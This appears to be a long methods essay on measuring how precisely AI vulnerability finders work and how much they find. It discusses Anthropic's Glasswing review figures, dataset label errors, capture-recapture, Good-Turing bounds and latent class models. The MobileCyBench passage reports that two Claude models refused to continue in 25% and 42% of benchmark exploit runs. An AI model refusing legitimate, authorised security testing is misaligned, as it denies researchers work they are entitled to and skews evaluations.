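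Readers can filter Anthropic's counts by the severity Claude assigned, so an evaluator could calculate a true positive rate for each severity level and weight each rate by the number of candidates at that level. That would remove the bias due to severity, but not bias from anything else that influenced which candidates were checked, such as which projects the firms were working on. A random sample of the unreviewed candidates would be more convincing, as explained in the later section on expert reviews.

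Between late August and early November, the programme added 11,813 candidates but only 1,368 reviews. Over that period, the true positive rate rose from 91.4% to 94.2%, while the minimum precision over all candidates fell from 17.5% to 15.8%.

### Why duplicates and unfixed bugs count as true

The true positive rate includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings because the firms give their verdicts before the maintainers see the reports. At that point, Anthropic doesn't know which bugs someone else has already reported or which ones the maintainers will want to fix.

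Anthropic calls the number of true positives only one proxy for the programme's impact. It considers the number of patches more reliable, although patches take much longer to appear.

### Reports that skipped review

Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, 3,225 (63%) of them without review by an outside firm. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, and projects that enrol in OSS Scanner routinely receive them. Anthropic warns that these reports may contain false positives.

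The number was higher in October. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, cites an Anthropic statement that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted everything in bulk. Anthropic later found that many reported findings duplicated its other findings, and it removed these from the count, along with some it had withdrawn. These changes probably account for much of the decrease, but maintainers had already received the reports.

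The 94.2% rate covers only the reviewed reports. If the firms were right about the 1,862 findings they confirmed, precision among all reports sent to maintainers is between 37% and 100%.

The firms had confirmed another 4,147 findings but had not reported them to maintainers. Anthropic says that it and the firms lack the capacity to report many confirmed bugs. Some of the 4,147 are presumably duplicates that didn't need reporting.

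### VulnCheck's criticisms

VulnCheck has repeatedly questioned Anthropic's figures. It has a commercial interest in the dispute because it sells vulnerability data and advertises its products alongside its analyses. *Glasswing* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick, compares VulnCheck's claims with Anthropic's dashboard. KIberblick also has an interest, since it runs its own AI vulnerability search.

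One criticism is that few of the findings have led to fixes. Using Anthropic's ledger, which lists individual findings and their status, VulnCheck counted 217 fixes for 37,966 findings, and only 15 new fixes since September. KIberblick points out that the dashboard gives 629 patched findings, of which the ledger marks only 217 as "fixed". The dashboard's count had risen by 208 since VulnCheck's September analysis. Maintainers also cannot fix candidates that nobody has sent them. They had patched 12% of the findings reported to them, and many of those reports were recent.

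Part of the complaint is still valid. Garrity noticed the same kind of mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patched findings and the ledger showed 202 fixed ones. Anthropic's glossary defines "patched upstream" but not "fixed", so outsiders can't reconcile the two counts.

VulnCheck also doubts the true positive rate because the ledger contains far more duplicates (1,654) and withdrawn findings (419) than fixes. Anthropic's definitions resolve most of this doubt. A duplicate or withdrawn finding can still be a real bug, and Anthropic withdraws some entries only because editing their details requires creating a new entry. But some withdrawals are retractions, and Anthropic does not say how many. If a firm had confirmed a finding that Anthropic later retracted as false, the true positive rate should fall.

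VulnCheck's objection could lower the rate for reviewed findings by at most about 11 percentage points, far less than the uncertainty about the unreviewed ones. If the firms had confirmed all 419 withdrawn findings and every one was false, the rate would be 5,590/6,376, or 88%. If all 1,654 duplicates were also among the confirmed findings, removing them from both counts would reduce the rate to 83%.

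Poireault made the opposite mistake by describing the 5,276 ledger entries that are neither duplicates nor withdrawn as "validated". An entry can stay in the ledger because nobody has examined it. Anthropic had sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without outside review.

VulnCheck's question about why the true positive rate rose is harder to answer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that by August 26 the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings and confirmed 4,576.

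| | August 26 | November 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 5,008 | 6,376 | +1,368 |
| Confirmed | 4,576 | 6,009 | +1,433 |
| Not confirmed | 432 | 367 | −65 |
| True positive rate | 91.4% | 94.2% | +2.8 points |

Confirmations increased by 65 more than reviews did, so new reviews cannot explain the whole rise. Even if the firms had confirmed every new finding they reviewed, the rate would have reached only 93.2%. The firms may have reversed some earlier rejections, or Anthropic may have removed rejected findings from the count. Some findings may also have been under review in August and received a verdict later. Anthropic lists several changes to its counting in the November update, but none explains the discrepancy. Reversing mistaken rejections would make the rate more accurate, while removing rejected findings would inflate it.

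VulnCheck is also right that OSS Scanner shifts the work of validation to maintainers, although enrolment is voluntary. This changes the evidence about Claude's precision, because maintainers become the reference standard for these findings while the firms remain the standard for the others. Firms confirm any real bug, but maintainers may accept only vulnerabilities that matter to their project, as curl's do. Pooling the two sets of verdicts would be differential verification, and the combined rate would change with the share of findings each group judged, even if the quality of Claude's findings stayed the same.

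## Estimating recall without a complete list of vulnerabilities

In the running example, the model found 700 of the 1,400 real vulnerabilities, so its recall was 50%. An evaluator can estimate the number found by checking a sample of the model's findings. But the total also includes the 700 vulnerabilities the model missed, and there is no list of those to sample from.

The Begg–Greenes correction fills this gap by sampling the functions that the model did not flag. But an open-ended search has no natural units to count as negative cases. Many flaws involve several functions, and vulnerable functions are so rare that experts might have to read thousands to find a few.

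Sampling works better when software comes in small, separate units. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes a screen for vulnerable AI agent skills. The researchers reviewed samples of the skills the screen had excluded and estimated that it had missed about 39 vulnerable ones, which gives a recall of about 89% (interval 83% to 93%).

For ordinary programs, a complete list may be impossible even in principle. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that a general method for listing every vulnerable state of a program would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. Turing proved that no method can do this. Spring concludes that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is, for practical purposes, unlimited.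 That conclusion goes further than the proof, because one version of a program has a finite amount of code and therefore a finite number of root causes, if each is a mistake in particular lines, although nobody can show that a list of them is complete.

Evaluators therefore replace the true total with a list of known or planted flaws, the combined findings of several tools, or an estimate based on how much those findings overlap.

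### Lists of known flaws

The simplest substitute for a complete list is a set of published vulnerabilities. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* defines recall as the share of known vulnerabilities that at least one finding correctly explains. Its tool produced such a finding for 39 of 50 recent CVEs, a recall of 78%.

Such a list is little help in estimating precision. The tool made 7.9 findings for every known vulnerability it matched, so precision could be as low as 13% if all the others were false. But many of the others seemed reasonable to the researchers. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) has the same difficulty. Two general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, each searched for 110 known flaws in C and C++ projects. Together they made 131 matches in 220 attempts, a recall of 60%. The study gives their precision as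 131 out of 407 reports, or 32%, which counts a report of a real flaw as false if the flaw was missing from the list.

A list also measures recall only for the kinds of flaws it contains. *Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) reports 90% recall, but only for out-of-bounds memory accesses. Recall can depend on the number of flaws in each file too. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), the model Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws in C files that contained one, 55% in files with three and 39% in files with nine. A benchmark with one flaw per file would therefore overstate the model's recall on files with several.

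Companies can build lists of known flaws from their own records. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, did this at Airbnb, using its bug bounty programme, outside penetration tests and internal reports. They reasoned that a flaw must be present just before its fix and absent just after. When models reviewed the code change that had introduced each flaw, the best one found 57% of 40 flaws (95% interval 42% to 72%). When models searched the repository as it stood before the fix, the best one found 69% of 49 (56% to 81%).

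These flaws are closer than public CVEs to what a reviewer at Airbnb would face, but somebody had already found all of them. Authorisation flaws were heavily over-represented, which Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri attribute to the ways Airbnb finds vulnerabilities. They also excluded from the first test any flaws that took several code changes to introduce, and those may be harder to spot. They tuned the model's instructions without holding back separate test cases, so the 57% may be too high.

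### Planted flaws

An evaluator who plants flaws in a program knows how many planted flaws there are to find. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) mentions planting flaws as a way to measure how often security testers find vulnerabilities. The evaluator can also use the result to estimate how many natural flaws the program contains. If a model finds 80% of the planted flaws and 400 natural ones, the program should contain about 500 natural flaws.

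Estimating recall from planted flaws works only if they are as hard to find as the natural ones. Suppose an evaluator plants 100 slightly easier flaws in the running example's code, and the model finds 70 of them along with its usual 700 natural ones. The evaluator would estimate a total of 1,000 natural flaws and a recall of 70%, when the true figures are 1,400 and 50%.

Planting flaws does not guarantee a complete answer key either. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested whether models could spot rule violations inserted into records of financial agents' actions, and its first answer key was wrong. The researchers then kept a task only if the full set of violations in it exactly matched the key. They could check this because their rules were written in code. Real programs have no comparable set of rules that defines every vulnerability, so a model may correctly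 report a natural flaw that the answer key omits.

### Errors in the lists

Many widely used lists contain entries that aren't vulnerabilities. Researchers often build these lists from commits (recorded code changes) that fixed a vulnerability, and label every function those commits changed as vulnerable.

*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives an example from zstd, a compression library. One commit changed four functions, and the BigVul dataset lists all four as vulnerable. The commit only added debugging messages to three of them. The fourth lacked a check on the size of the output buffer, and a test input made it write one byte past the end.

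Earlier audits had found many such errors. Zhang and Chen cite one by Risse and colleagues, who read 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets and judged only 39, 47 and 65 to be vulnerable. Most audits had covered no more than about 100 functions per dataset because auditing takes so much work. Zhang and Chen had an AI agent, Claude Opus 5, examine all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in three datasets of C and C++ code. The agent rebuilt the old software, tried to trigger the flaw and repeated successful attacks on the fixed version. This took about 20 minutes per function and cost about $60,000 in total.

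To overturn a label, the agent had to show that an attack had failed despite reaching the disputed code, and that the detection tool could have noticed the flaw. It also had to explain from the source code why the function wasn't responsible. Otherwise the case stayed undecided.

| Outcome | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 40.5% | 92.2% | 55.7% | 57.2% |
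| Label corrected | 43.4% | 1.4% | 10.6% | 19.0% |
| Attacked but undecided | 13.6% | 6.2% | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| Not successfully tested | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Functions | 10,900 | 6,004 | 18,945 | 35,849 |

If the agent's decisions are right, between 57% and 81% of the labels are correct, depending on how the unresolved cases turn out. For BigVul the range is 40% to 57%, and for PrimeVul it is 92% to 99%.

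Zhang and Chen checked the agent by having two of the paper's authors review 581 randomly chosen cases without knowing what the agent had decided. The reviewers upheld 90% to 92% of the confirmations, depending on the dataset, and 93% to 99% of the corrections. The agent also agreed with Risse and colleagues on 71 of 92 BigVul functions, about as closely as two earlier human audits agreed with each other. In most of the disagreements, the agent confirmed a function that Risse and colleagues considered secure. "Confirmed" here means that the function contains a defect that shows up when the code runs. The defect may differ from the one in the CVE record, and an attacker may be unable to reach it.

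The corrections lowered the F1 scores of five existing vulnerability detectors, with no change to the detectors' parameters. F1, which combines precision and recall, fell by 0.04 to 0.27 on BigVul and by 0.05 to 0.09 on DiverseVul. Recall barely changed for some detectors. On BigVul, LineVul's precision fell from 91% to 47%, while its recall went from 81% to 82%. LineVul had evidently flagged the mislabelled and undecided functions about as often as the confirmed ones, probably because it was trained on the same kind of faulty labels.

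A finder that didn't learn from those labels would lose recall instead. If a share e of the list is mislabelled, then:

measured recall = (1 − e) × true recall + e × (share of mislabelled functions that the finder flags)

Suppose 40% of the entries are functions mislabelled as vulnerable, and a finder flags 80% of the real flaws and 10% of the mislabelled functions. Its measured recall is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.10, or 52%. This is lower than 80% because each mislabelled function that the finder correctly leaves unflagged counts as a miss.

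Keeping only the confirmed functions removes most of this error but may introduce another. Some of the undecided functions probably contain flaws that are hard to trigger. If those flaws are also hard to find, leaving them out will make recall look too high.

### Pooling the findings of several tools

An evaluator can also run several finders on the same software, check their findings and pool the real flaws. Each finder's recall is then measured as the share of the pool it found. This overstates its recall of all the flaws in the software unless the pool is complete.

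*MobileCyBench* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) tested five AI agents on 13 Android apps. An agent had two hours to produce one working exploit. A harness then replayed the exploit and checked whether it broke any of the app's security properties, such as a rule about who may unlock a door. To identify the flaw behind each success, the researchers replayed the exploit on vulnerable and patched versions of the app. They had such pairs for 24 flaws, 23 of which were found while they were building and running the benchmark. The agents exploited 19 of the 24.

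| Agent | Flaws found | Share of the 24 in the bank | Share of the 19 that any agent found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with GPT-5.6-Sol | 14 | 58% | 74% |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.5 | 13 | 54% | 68% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 10 | 42% | 53% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 9 | 38% | 47% |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.2 | 6 | 25% | 32% |

Both percentages probably overstate recall. At least one flaw entered the bank because an agent in the test discovered it, so the agents were scored partly against their own findings. The pool also depends on how the researchers ran the agents. With only the packaged app, the agents found 12 flaws. When they also had the source code, they found 17, including seven that a pool built only from the first set of runs would have left out.

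When a new agent finds flaws that aren't in the bank, the measured recall of the other agents falls. If a sixth agent found six new flaws, the bank would grow from 24 to 30 and the top agent's share would drop from 58% to 47%, although its performance had not changed. If the evaluator instead kept the bank at 24, the sixth agent would get no credit for finding them. Zhang and colleagues warn that a benchmark with a fixed set of known flaws measures only rediscovery. Their harness can recognise an exploit for an unknown flaw, and they can identify the flaw later without rerunning the agent. They say they cannot claim to cover all the flaws in an app, because nobody knows how many there are.

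Comparing the recall of two finders doesn't require knowing the total number of flaws. GPT-5.6-Sol found 14 flaws and Opus 4.8 found nine, so GPT-5.6-Sol's recall was about 1.6 times as high, whether the apps contain 24 flaws or 240. This ratio holds only under the conditions of the test. Opus 4.8 refused to continue in 25% of its runs and Opus 5 in 42%, so their scores depend on how often they refused as well as on how well they find flaws.

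### Capture–recapture

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second sample. If a tenth of the second sample has marks, the first catch probably contained about a tenth of all the fish. *Estimating regional prevalence of chronic hepatitis C with a capture-recapture analysis* calls this the Lincoln–Petersen method and applies it to patients who appear in more than one set of medical records.

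For software, let N be the unknown number of flaws. One finder reports n₁ real flaws, another reports n₂, and m flaws appear on both lists. If the first finder is equally likely to find any flaw, whether or not the second has found it, then its share of the second finder's list should match its share of all flaws:

m / n₂ = n₁ / N

Solving for N gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

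The first finder's estimated recall is m / n₂. In the running example, suppose a second model finds 600 real flaws, of which 300 are among the first model's 700. The estimated total is 700 × 600 / 300, or 1,400, and the first model's estimated recall is 300/600, or 50%. Both estimates are correct. With these numbers, chance would move the estimated total by about 85 in either direction.

*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, another medical study, lists six conditions for the method. Every case must be real and meet the same definition in both sources. The sources must cover the same place and period, and the population must not change. Cases must be equally easy to capture, the researchers must recognise every case that appears twice, and the sources must be independent.

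An evaluator can satisfy some of these conditions by giving both finders the same frozen copy of the software. *Vulnerability Forecasting* describes a 2015 proposal by the security researcher Dan Geer, in which one team looks for vulnerabilities and leaves them unfixed so that a second team can find them again. If the developers fixed them before the second team searched, the overlap between the two teams' findings would be too small.

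### When some flaws are harder to find

The condition that all flaws are equally easy to find is almost never true. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws, each of which a finder reports with probability 0.8, and 100 hard ones, with probability 0.1. Two finders have these same probabilities and work independently. On average, they produce:

| | Flaws | Found by each finder | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
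| Easy | 100 | 80 | 64 |
| Hard | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 90 | 65 |

The estimated total is 90 × 90 / 65, or about 125 flaws, but the true total is 200. Each finder's recall therefore appears to be 65/90, or 72%, when it is 90/200, or 45%. Together the finders reported 115 different flaws, so by this estimate they missed about 10, when they missed 85.

The estimate of the total number of flaws is too low, even though neither finder influenced the other, because the second finder's list consists mostly of easy flaws, which the first finder is good at finding. Benchmarks of known flaws can have the same bias. The first finder would score 72% on a benchmark made from the second finder's 90 flaws, which is higher than its recall across all flaws.

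Finders with opposite strengths cause the reverse error. If the second finder reported the hard flaws with probability 0.8 and the easy ones with probability 0.1, each finder would still report 90, but only 16 would be on both lists. The estimated total would be 506, and recall would appear to be 18%. Two language models trained on similar data seem more likely to find the same flaws easy, so underestimating the total is the greater risk.

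The results from MobileCyBench show such an underestimate. The agents found 12 flaws without source code and 17 with it, and 10 flaws were in both sets. Treating the two conditions as two finders gives an estimated total of 12 × 17 / 10, or about 20 flaws, but the bank already contains 24. The same five agents worked under both conditions, so a large overlap is unsurprising.

Estimating the easy and hard flaws separately would correct the estimate in the made-up example, because 80 × 80 / 64 and 10 × 10 / 1 are both 100. In practice, an evaluator can group flaws by type but cannot observe how hard they were to find. The estimate for the hard group would also depend on a single shared flaw. It would fall to 50 if there were two shared flaws, and the formula would divide by zero if there were none.

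### False findings and missed matches

False findings usually raise the estimated total because they lengthen one finder's list but add little to the overlap, since the other finder is unlikely to make the same mistake. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* cites Brenner's result that if one of the two sources contains false cases, the estimated total is too high by a factor of one divided by that source's precision.

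The table shows this for the running example, where the two models find 700 and 600 real flaws. With false findings included, each list has 1,000 entries.

| False findings left in | Calculation | Estimated total | Estimated recall of the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither list | 700 × 600 / 300 | 1,400 | 50% |
| First list only | 1,000 × 600 / 300 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Both lists | 1,000 × 1,000 / 300 | 3,333 | 30% |

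The first model's estimated recall is m / n₂, which depends only on the second model's list, so the first model's false findings don't affect it. An evaluator with little time for checking should therefore start with the second list. False findings can also offset another error by accident. In the example with easy and hard flaws, they would raise the estimated total from 125 to the correct 200 if both finders had a precision of 79%.

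A similar error occurred in Scotland, where researchers used several databases to estimate how many people currently inject drugs. One of the databases also included people who had stopped. *Incomplete contingency tables with censored cells* found that ignoring this gave significantly larger estimates.

Recognising when two findings describe the same flaw is also difficult. *Adult mortality before and during the first wave of COVID-19 pandemic*, which matched names across lists of deaths in Yemen, explains that missed matches make the estimate too high and wrong matches make it too low. If the evaluator recognised only 240 of the 300 shared flaws in the running example, the estimated total would rise to 1,750 and estimated recall would fall to 40%.

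Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, avoid matching individual findings. Two inspectors examine the same items, and the method uses only the number of defects each reports per item. If both tend to report more defects on the same items, they are probably detecting the same defects. But the method assumes that every item has the same expected number of defects. Software files vary greatly in size and quality, so two finders would both report more flaws in the worst files even if they never found the same flaw. The method would count this as overlap and underestimate the total number of flaws.

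### Two finders with the same harness

Checking both lists with a harness removes many false findings, but the estimate then covers only flaws the harness can confirm. Suppose the harness confirms 80% of the real flaws every time and never confirms the other 20%, perhaps because they cause no crash. Leaving false findings aside, the lists in the running example shrink to 560 and 480, with 240 in common. The estimated total is 560 × 480 / 240, or 1,120, which leaves out the 280 real flaws that the harness never confirms.

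The first model's recall after filtering would appear to be 50% (560/1,120), when it is really 40% (560/1,400). Adding more finders would not correct this error if they all used this harness.

If the harness instead misses a random 20% of real findings each time, the lists would still have 560 and 480 entries, but they would share only 192, because the harness must confirm a shared flaw twice. The estimated total would be the correct 1,400. Real harnesses probably miss some flaws at random and others consistently. A timeout may be random, but a sanitizer will never detect a missing permission check.

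### Estimating from repeated discoveries

Spring rejects capture–recapture for flaws found by fuzzing. He argues that it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause, and that the two sets of results the method compares are not statistically independent. Better matching of crashes to causes can reduce the first problem, but the second is harder to solve because even finders that work separately tend to find the same easy flaws.

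*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses a different method, also from ecology, which counts how often each thing turns up in one long search. Things found only once or twice are the most informative about what is still missing. The method allows for some flaws being much rarer than others.

In one test, Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image library for a week and recorded the path that each input took through the program. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path is:

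f₁ / n = 447 / 63,600,000, or about 7 in a million

Here f₁ is the number of paths seen once and n is the number of inputs. This works because, if we remove one input at random, the chance that no other input took its path is f₁ / n. The next input has nearly the same chance of taking a new path.

The fuzzer had found no crashes, so any input that caused a detectable memory error would have to take a new path. The chance that the next input would reveal such an error was therefore also at most about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

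A related formula, by the statistician Anne Chao, gives a lower bound on the total number. For a finder that an evaluator runs t times, let D be the number of different flaws found, f₁ the number found in exactly one run and f₂ the number found in exactly two:

N ≥ D + ((t − 1) / t) × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

If one finder runs ten times on the same 100 easy and 100 hard flaws, it finds 165 different flaws on average, 38.7 of them once and 19.4 twice. The formula gives 165 + 0.9 × 38.7² / 38.8, or 200, which is correct. With only two runs, it would give 125, like the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. More runs help because the easy flaws turn up so often that they no longer affect the counts of flaws found once or twice.

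If there were also 100 flaws that this finder could never find, the estimate would still be 200, and the ten runs would appear to have found 83% of the flaws when they had found only 55%. The formula still gives a valid lower bound on the total, but treating that bound as the total makes the recall estimate too high. Böhme likewise limits his guarantees to inputs that the fuzzer can generate and errors that the sanitizer can detect.

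### What the Good–Turing bound covers

The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance of a new discovery, not the number of flaws left. A program could contain a thousand undiscovered flaws, each so hard to reach that the fuzzer will almost never trigger any of them.

The estimate also depends on who is searching. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to reports from pre-release testers to estimate the chance that an ordinary user will encounter a new defect. Attackers differ from ordinary users because they deliberately look for rare conditions. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the claim about fuzzing to an attacker whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's.

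The "upper bound" also holds only on average. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas simulated 50 reports about software with 20 equally common defects. The formula gave 8.1% on average, slightly above the true average of 7.7%, but it was at or above the true value in only 57% of the simulations. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that, however large the sample is, two populations can produce exactly the same sample even though the chance of a new discovery differs noticeably between them. Any method that makes no assumptions about the population can therefore be badly wrong in relative terms.

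Estimates are also less reliable when a finder learns as it searches. Böhme and Liyanage (2021) show in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that a fuzzer guided by its earlier results becomes more likely to find a particular error over time. An engineer who trusts the standard estimate may stop far too early, because reaching the acceptable level of risk could take orders of magnitude longer. In Böhme's week-long test, the estimated number of paths was about 6,400 after 12 hours, 5,200 after 24 hours and 5,400 after a week, so the first "lower bound" was well above the later estimates.

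AI agents that read notes from earlier runs are also adaptive. If they are told to avoid flaws already in the notes, nearly every flaw will appear only once, and the formulas will give a huge estimate of the number remaining. An evaluator using these methods should give every run the same instructions and no access to earlier findings.

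## Estimating error rates from several imperfect checks

Evaluators usually correct a finder's measured precision using a calibration set labelled by experts. If there is no such set, or the experts also make mistakes, evaluators can run several imperfect checks on the same findings and estimate each check's error rates from how often the checks agree.

A latent class model can estimate error rates from several imperfect checks. It treats the truth about each finding as unobserved, or "latent", and estimates the share of real findings and the error rates that best explain the checks' verdicts. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) reviews the early medical versions.

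Suppose a model makes 10,000 findings, of which 60% are real, and every finding goes through three checks:

| Check | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer replay | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 52% |
| LLM reviewer | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 70% |
| Human triager | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 56% |

The evaluator sees the last column and how often each combination of verdicts occurs, but nothing else in the table.

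### The likelihood for three checks

If the checks err independently among real findings and among false ones, all three confirm a real finding with probability 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.576 and a false one with probability 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.008. The expected share of all findings with three confirmations is then 0.60 × 0.576 + 0.40 × 0.008 = 0.3488, or 34.88%.

In general, let p be the share of findings that are real, and let xᵢ be 1 if check i confirms a finding and 0 if it rejects it. Then:

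P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p × A + (1 − p) × B

A is the probability that a real finding gets these verdicts. It is the product of Seᵢ for each check that confirms the finding and 1 − Seᵢ for each check that rejects it. B is the probability that a false finding gets the same verdicts, calculated with 1 − Spᵢ for each confirmation and Spᵢ for each rejection.

The likelihood of the data set is the product of P over all findings. The maximum likelihood estimates of p, Se and Sp are the values that maximize this product.

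### Counting the unknowns

Three checks can give eight combinations of verdicts. Their shares must add up to 100%, so only seven of them are independent. There are also seven unknowns: a sensitivity and a specificity for each check, and p.

| Design | Unknowns | Free proportions |
|---|---|---|
| One check, one population | 3 | 1 |
| Two checks, one population | 5 | 3 |
| Two checks, two populations, same error rates | 6 | 6 |
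| Three checks, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four checks, one population | 9 | 15 |

Two checks in one population are not enough. In the example, the sanitizer and the triager both confirm 39.2% of findings, the sanitizer alone confirms 12.8%, the triager alone 16.8%, and neither confirms 31.2%. All of the following explanations reproduce those four numbers exactly:

| Explanation | Precision of the finder | Sanitizer (Se / Sp) | Triager (Se / Sp) |
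|---|---|---|---|
| Neither check ever confirms a false finding | 74% | 0.70 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 1.00 |
| The true values | 60% | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.80 |
| The triager is perfect | 56% | 0.70 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| The sanitizer is perfect | 52% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 0.65 |
| Neither check ever rejects a real finding | 32% | 1.00 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.65 |

More findings would not distinguish these explanations, because they predict the same data. The evaluator has to add a third check, a second population or an outside assumption. Capture–recapture adds the assumption that neither list contains false findings, as in the first row of the table.

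### Solving the example by hand

Real findings tend to pass both of any two checks and false findings tend to fail both, so the verdicts rise and fall together. Covariance measures this. For two checks, it is the share of findings that both confirm minus the product of the two shares they confirm separately. For the sanitizer and the LLM reviewer:

0.448 − 0.52 × 0.70 = 0.084

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, show how this relates to accuracy. For checks that err independently, and verdicts coded as 0 and 1:

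covariance = p × (1 − p) × J₁ × J₂

| Pair | Calculation | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer and LLM reviewer | 0.24 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.084 |
| Sanitizer and triager | 0.24 × 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.1008 |
| LLM reviewer and triager | 0.24 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.072 |

The evaluator can calculate the covariances but doesn't know the numbers in the middle column. Dividing one covariance by another cancels the unknown p(1 − p) and the J of the check they share. The sanitizer's J is 1.4 times the LLM reviewer's (0.1008 / 0.072) and about 1.17 times the triager's (0.084 / 0.072). The evaluator can therefore rank the checks by J without knowing which findings are real.

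These ratios don't give the actual J values, because larger J values with a more lopsided mix of real and false findings would produce the same covariances. The shares of findings confirmed and the pairwise covariances are consistent with any precision from 40% to about 70%.

Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, resolve this with a three-way moment. It starts from the share of findings that all three checks confirm and subtracts the part that the separate shares and pairwise covariances already explain:

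0.3488 − (0.52 × 0.70 × 0.56) − (0.52 × 0.072) − (0.70 × 0.1008) − (0.56 × 0.084) = −0.01008

Under the model, this moment equals p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) × J₁ × J₂ × J₃. If the J values are positive, it is negative when more than half of the findings are real and positive when fewer than half are. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the three covariances removes the J values:

(1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p)) = −0.01008 / 0.02469 = −0.408

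Only p = 0.60 satisfies this. The rest follows quickly. For the sanitizer:

- J² = (0.084 × 0.1008 / 0.072) / 0.24 = 0.49, so J = 0.70
- Sensitivity = share confirmed + (1 − p) × J = 0.52 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.80
- Specificity = 1 − share confirmed + p × J = 0.48 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.90

The same steps recover the other two checks' error rates.

Real data would also contain sampling error. With 10,000 findings, the 95% margin on the estimated precision is about 2 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is about 6. Weak checks require far more data because the three-way moment is smaller. If all three had a J of 0.3, it would be only −0.0013, about the size of the chance variation across 10,000 findings.

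### Why "real" and "false" can change places

J² = 0.49 also has the solution J = −0.70. Taking the negative root for every check leads to another complete answer, in which 40% of findings are real and every check is wrong more often than right:

| | Intended answer | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Share real | 60% | 40% |
| Sanitizer (Se / Sp) | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.10 / 0.20 |
| LLM reviewer (Se / Sp) | 0.90 / 0.60 | 0.40 / 0.10 |
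| Triager (Se / Sp) | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.20 / 0.20 |

The two answers have the same likelihood because the model sorts findings into two groups, and the verdicts don't show which group contains the real vulnerabilities.

Evaluators therefore have to assume that J is positive. In the example, they need to assume this for only one check, because the positive covariances show that all three J values have the same sign. Jaffe and colleagues assume that more than half of the checks are better than chance. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, require a positive J for a language model that rates the same item repeatedly. They show that a set of labelled items makes this assumption unnecessary.

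A positive J is a plausible assumption for a careful human triager, but it would have been a poor one for the validation scripts that Chen audited, whose J may have been negative. If a check's J is exactly zero, it adds no information to the model, and the evaluator is left with only two useful checks, too few to estimate all the unknowns.

### Two checks in two populations

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to estimate error rates with only two checks. The evaluator applies both checks to two populations that contain different shares of real cases. If each check has the same error rates in both populations, there are six unknowns (four error rates and two shares), and the results provide six independent proportions, three from each population.

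Suppose the sanitizer and the triager also judge a second batch of findings, of which only 20% are real.

| | Sanitizer confirms | Triager confirms | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 52% | 56% | 0.1008 |
| Batch 2 | 24% | 32% | 0.0672 |
| Difference | 28 points | 24 points | |

Each difference in the share confirmed equals (p₁ − p₂) × J for that check. Multiplying the two differences gives 0.0672, which is (p₁ − p₂)² times both J values. Dividing each batch's covariance by this number cancels the J values again:

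- p₁(1 − p₁) / (p₁ − p₂)² = 0.1008 / 0.0672 = 1.5
- p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² = 0.0672 / 0.0672 = 1

These equations have two solutions: 60% and 20%, or their complements, 40% and 80%. If J is positive, the first solution is correct, and the sanitizer's J is 0.28 / 0.40, or 0.70.

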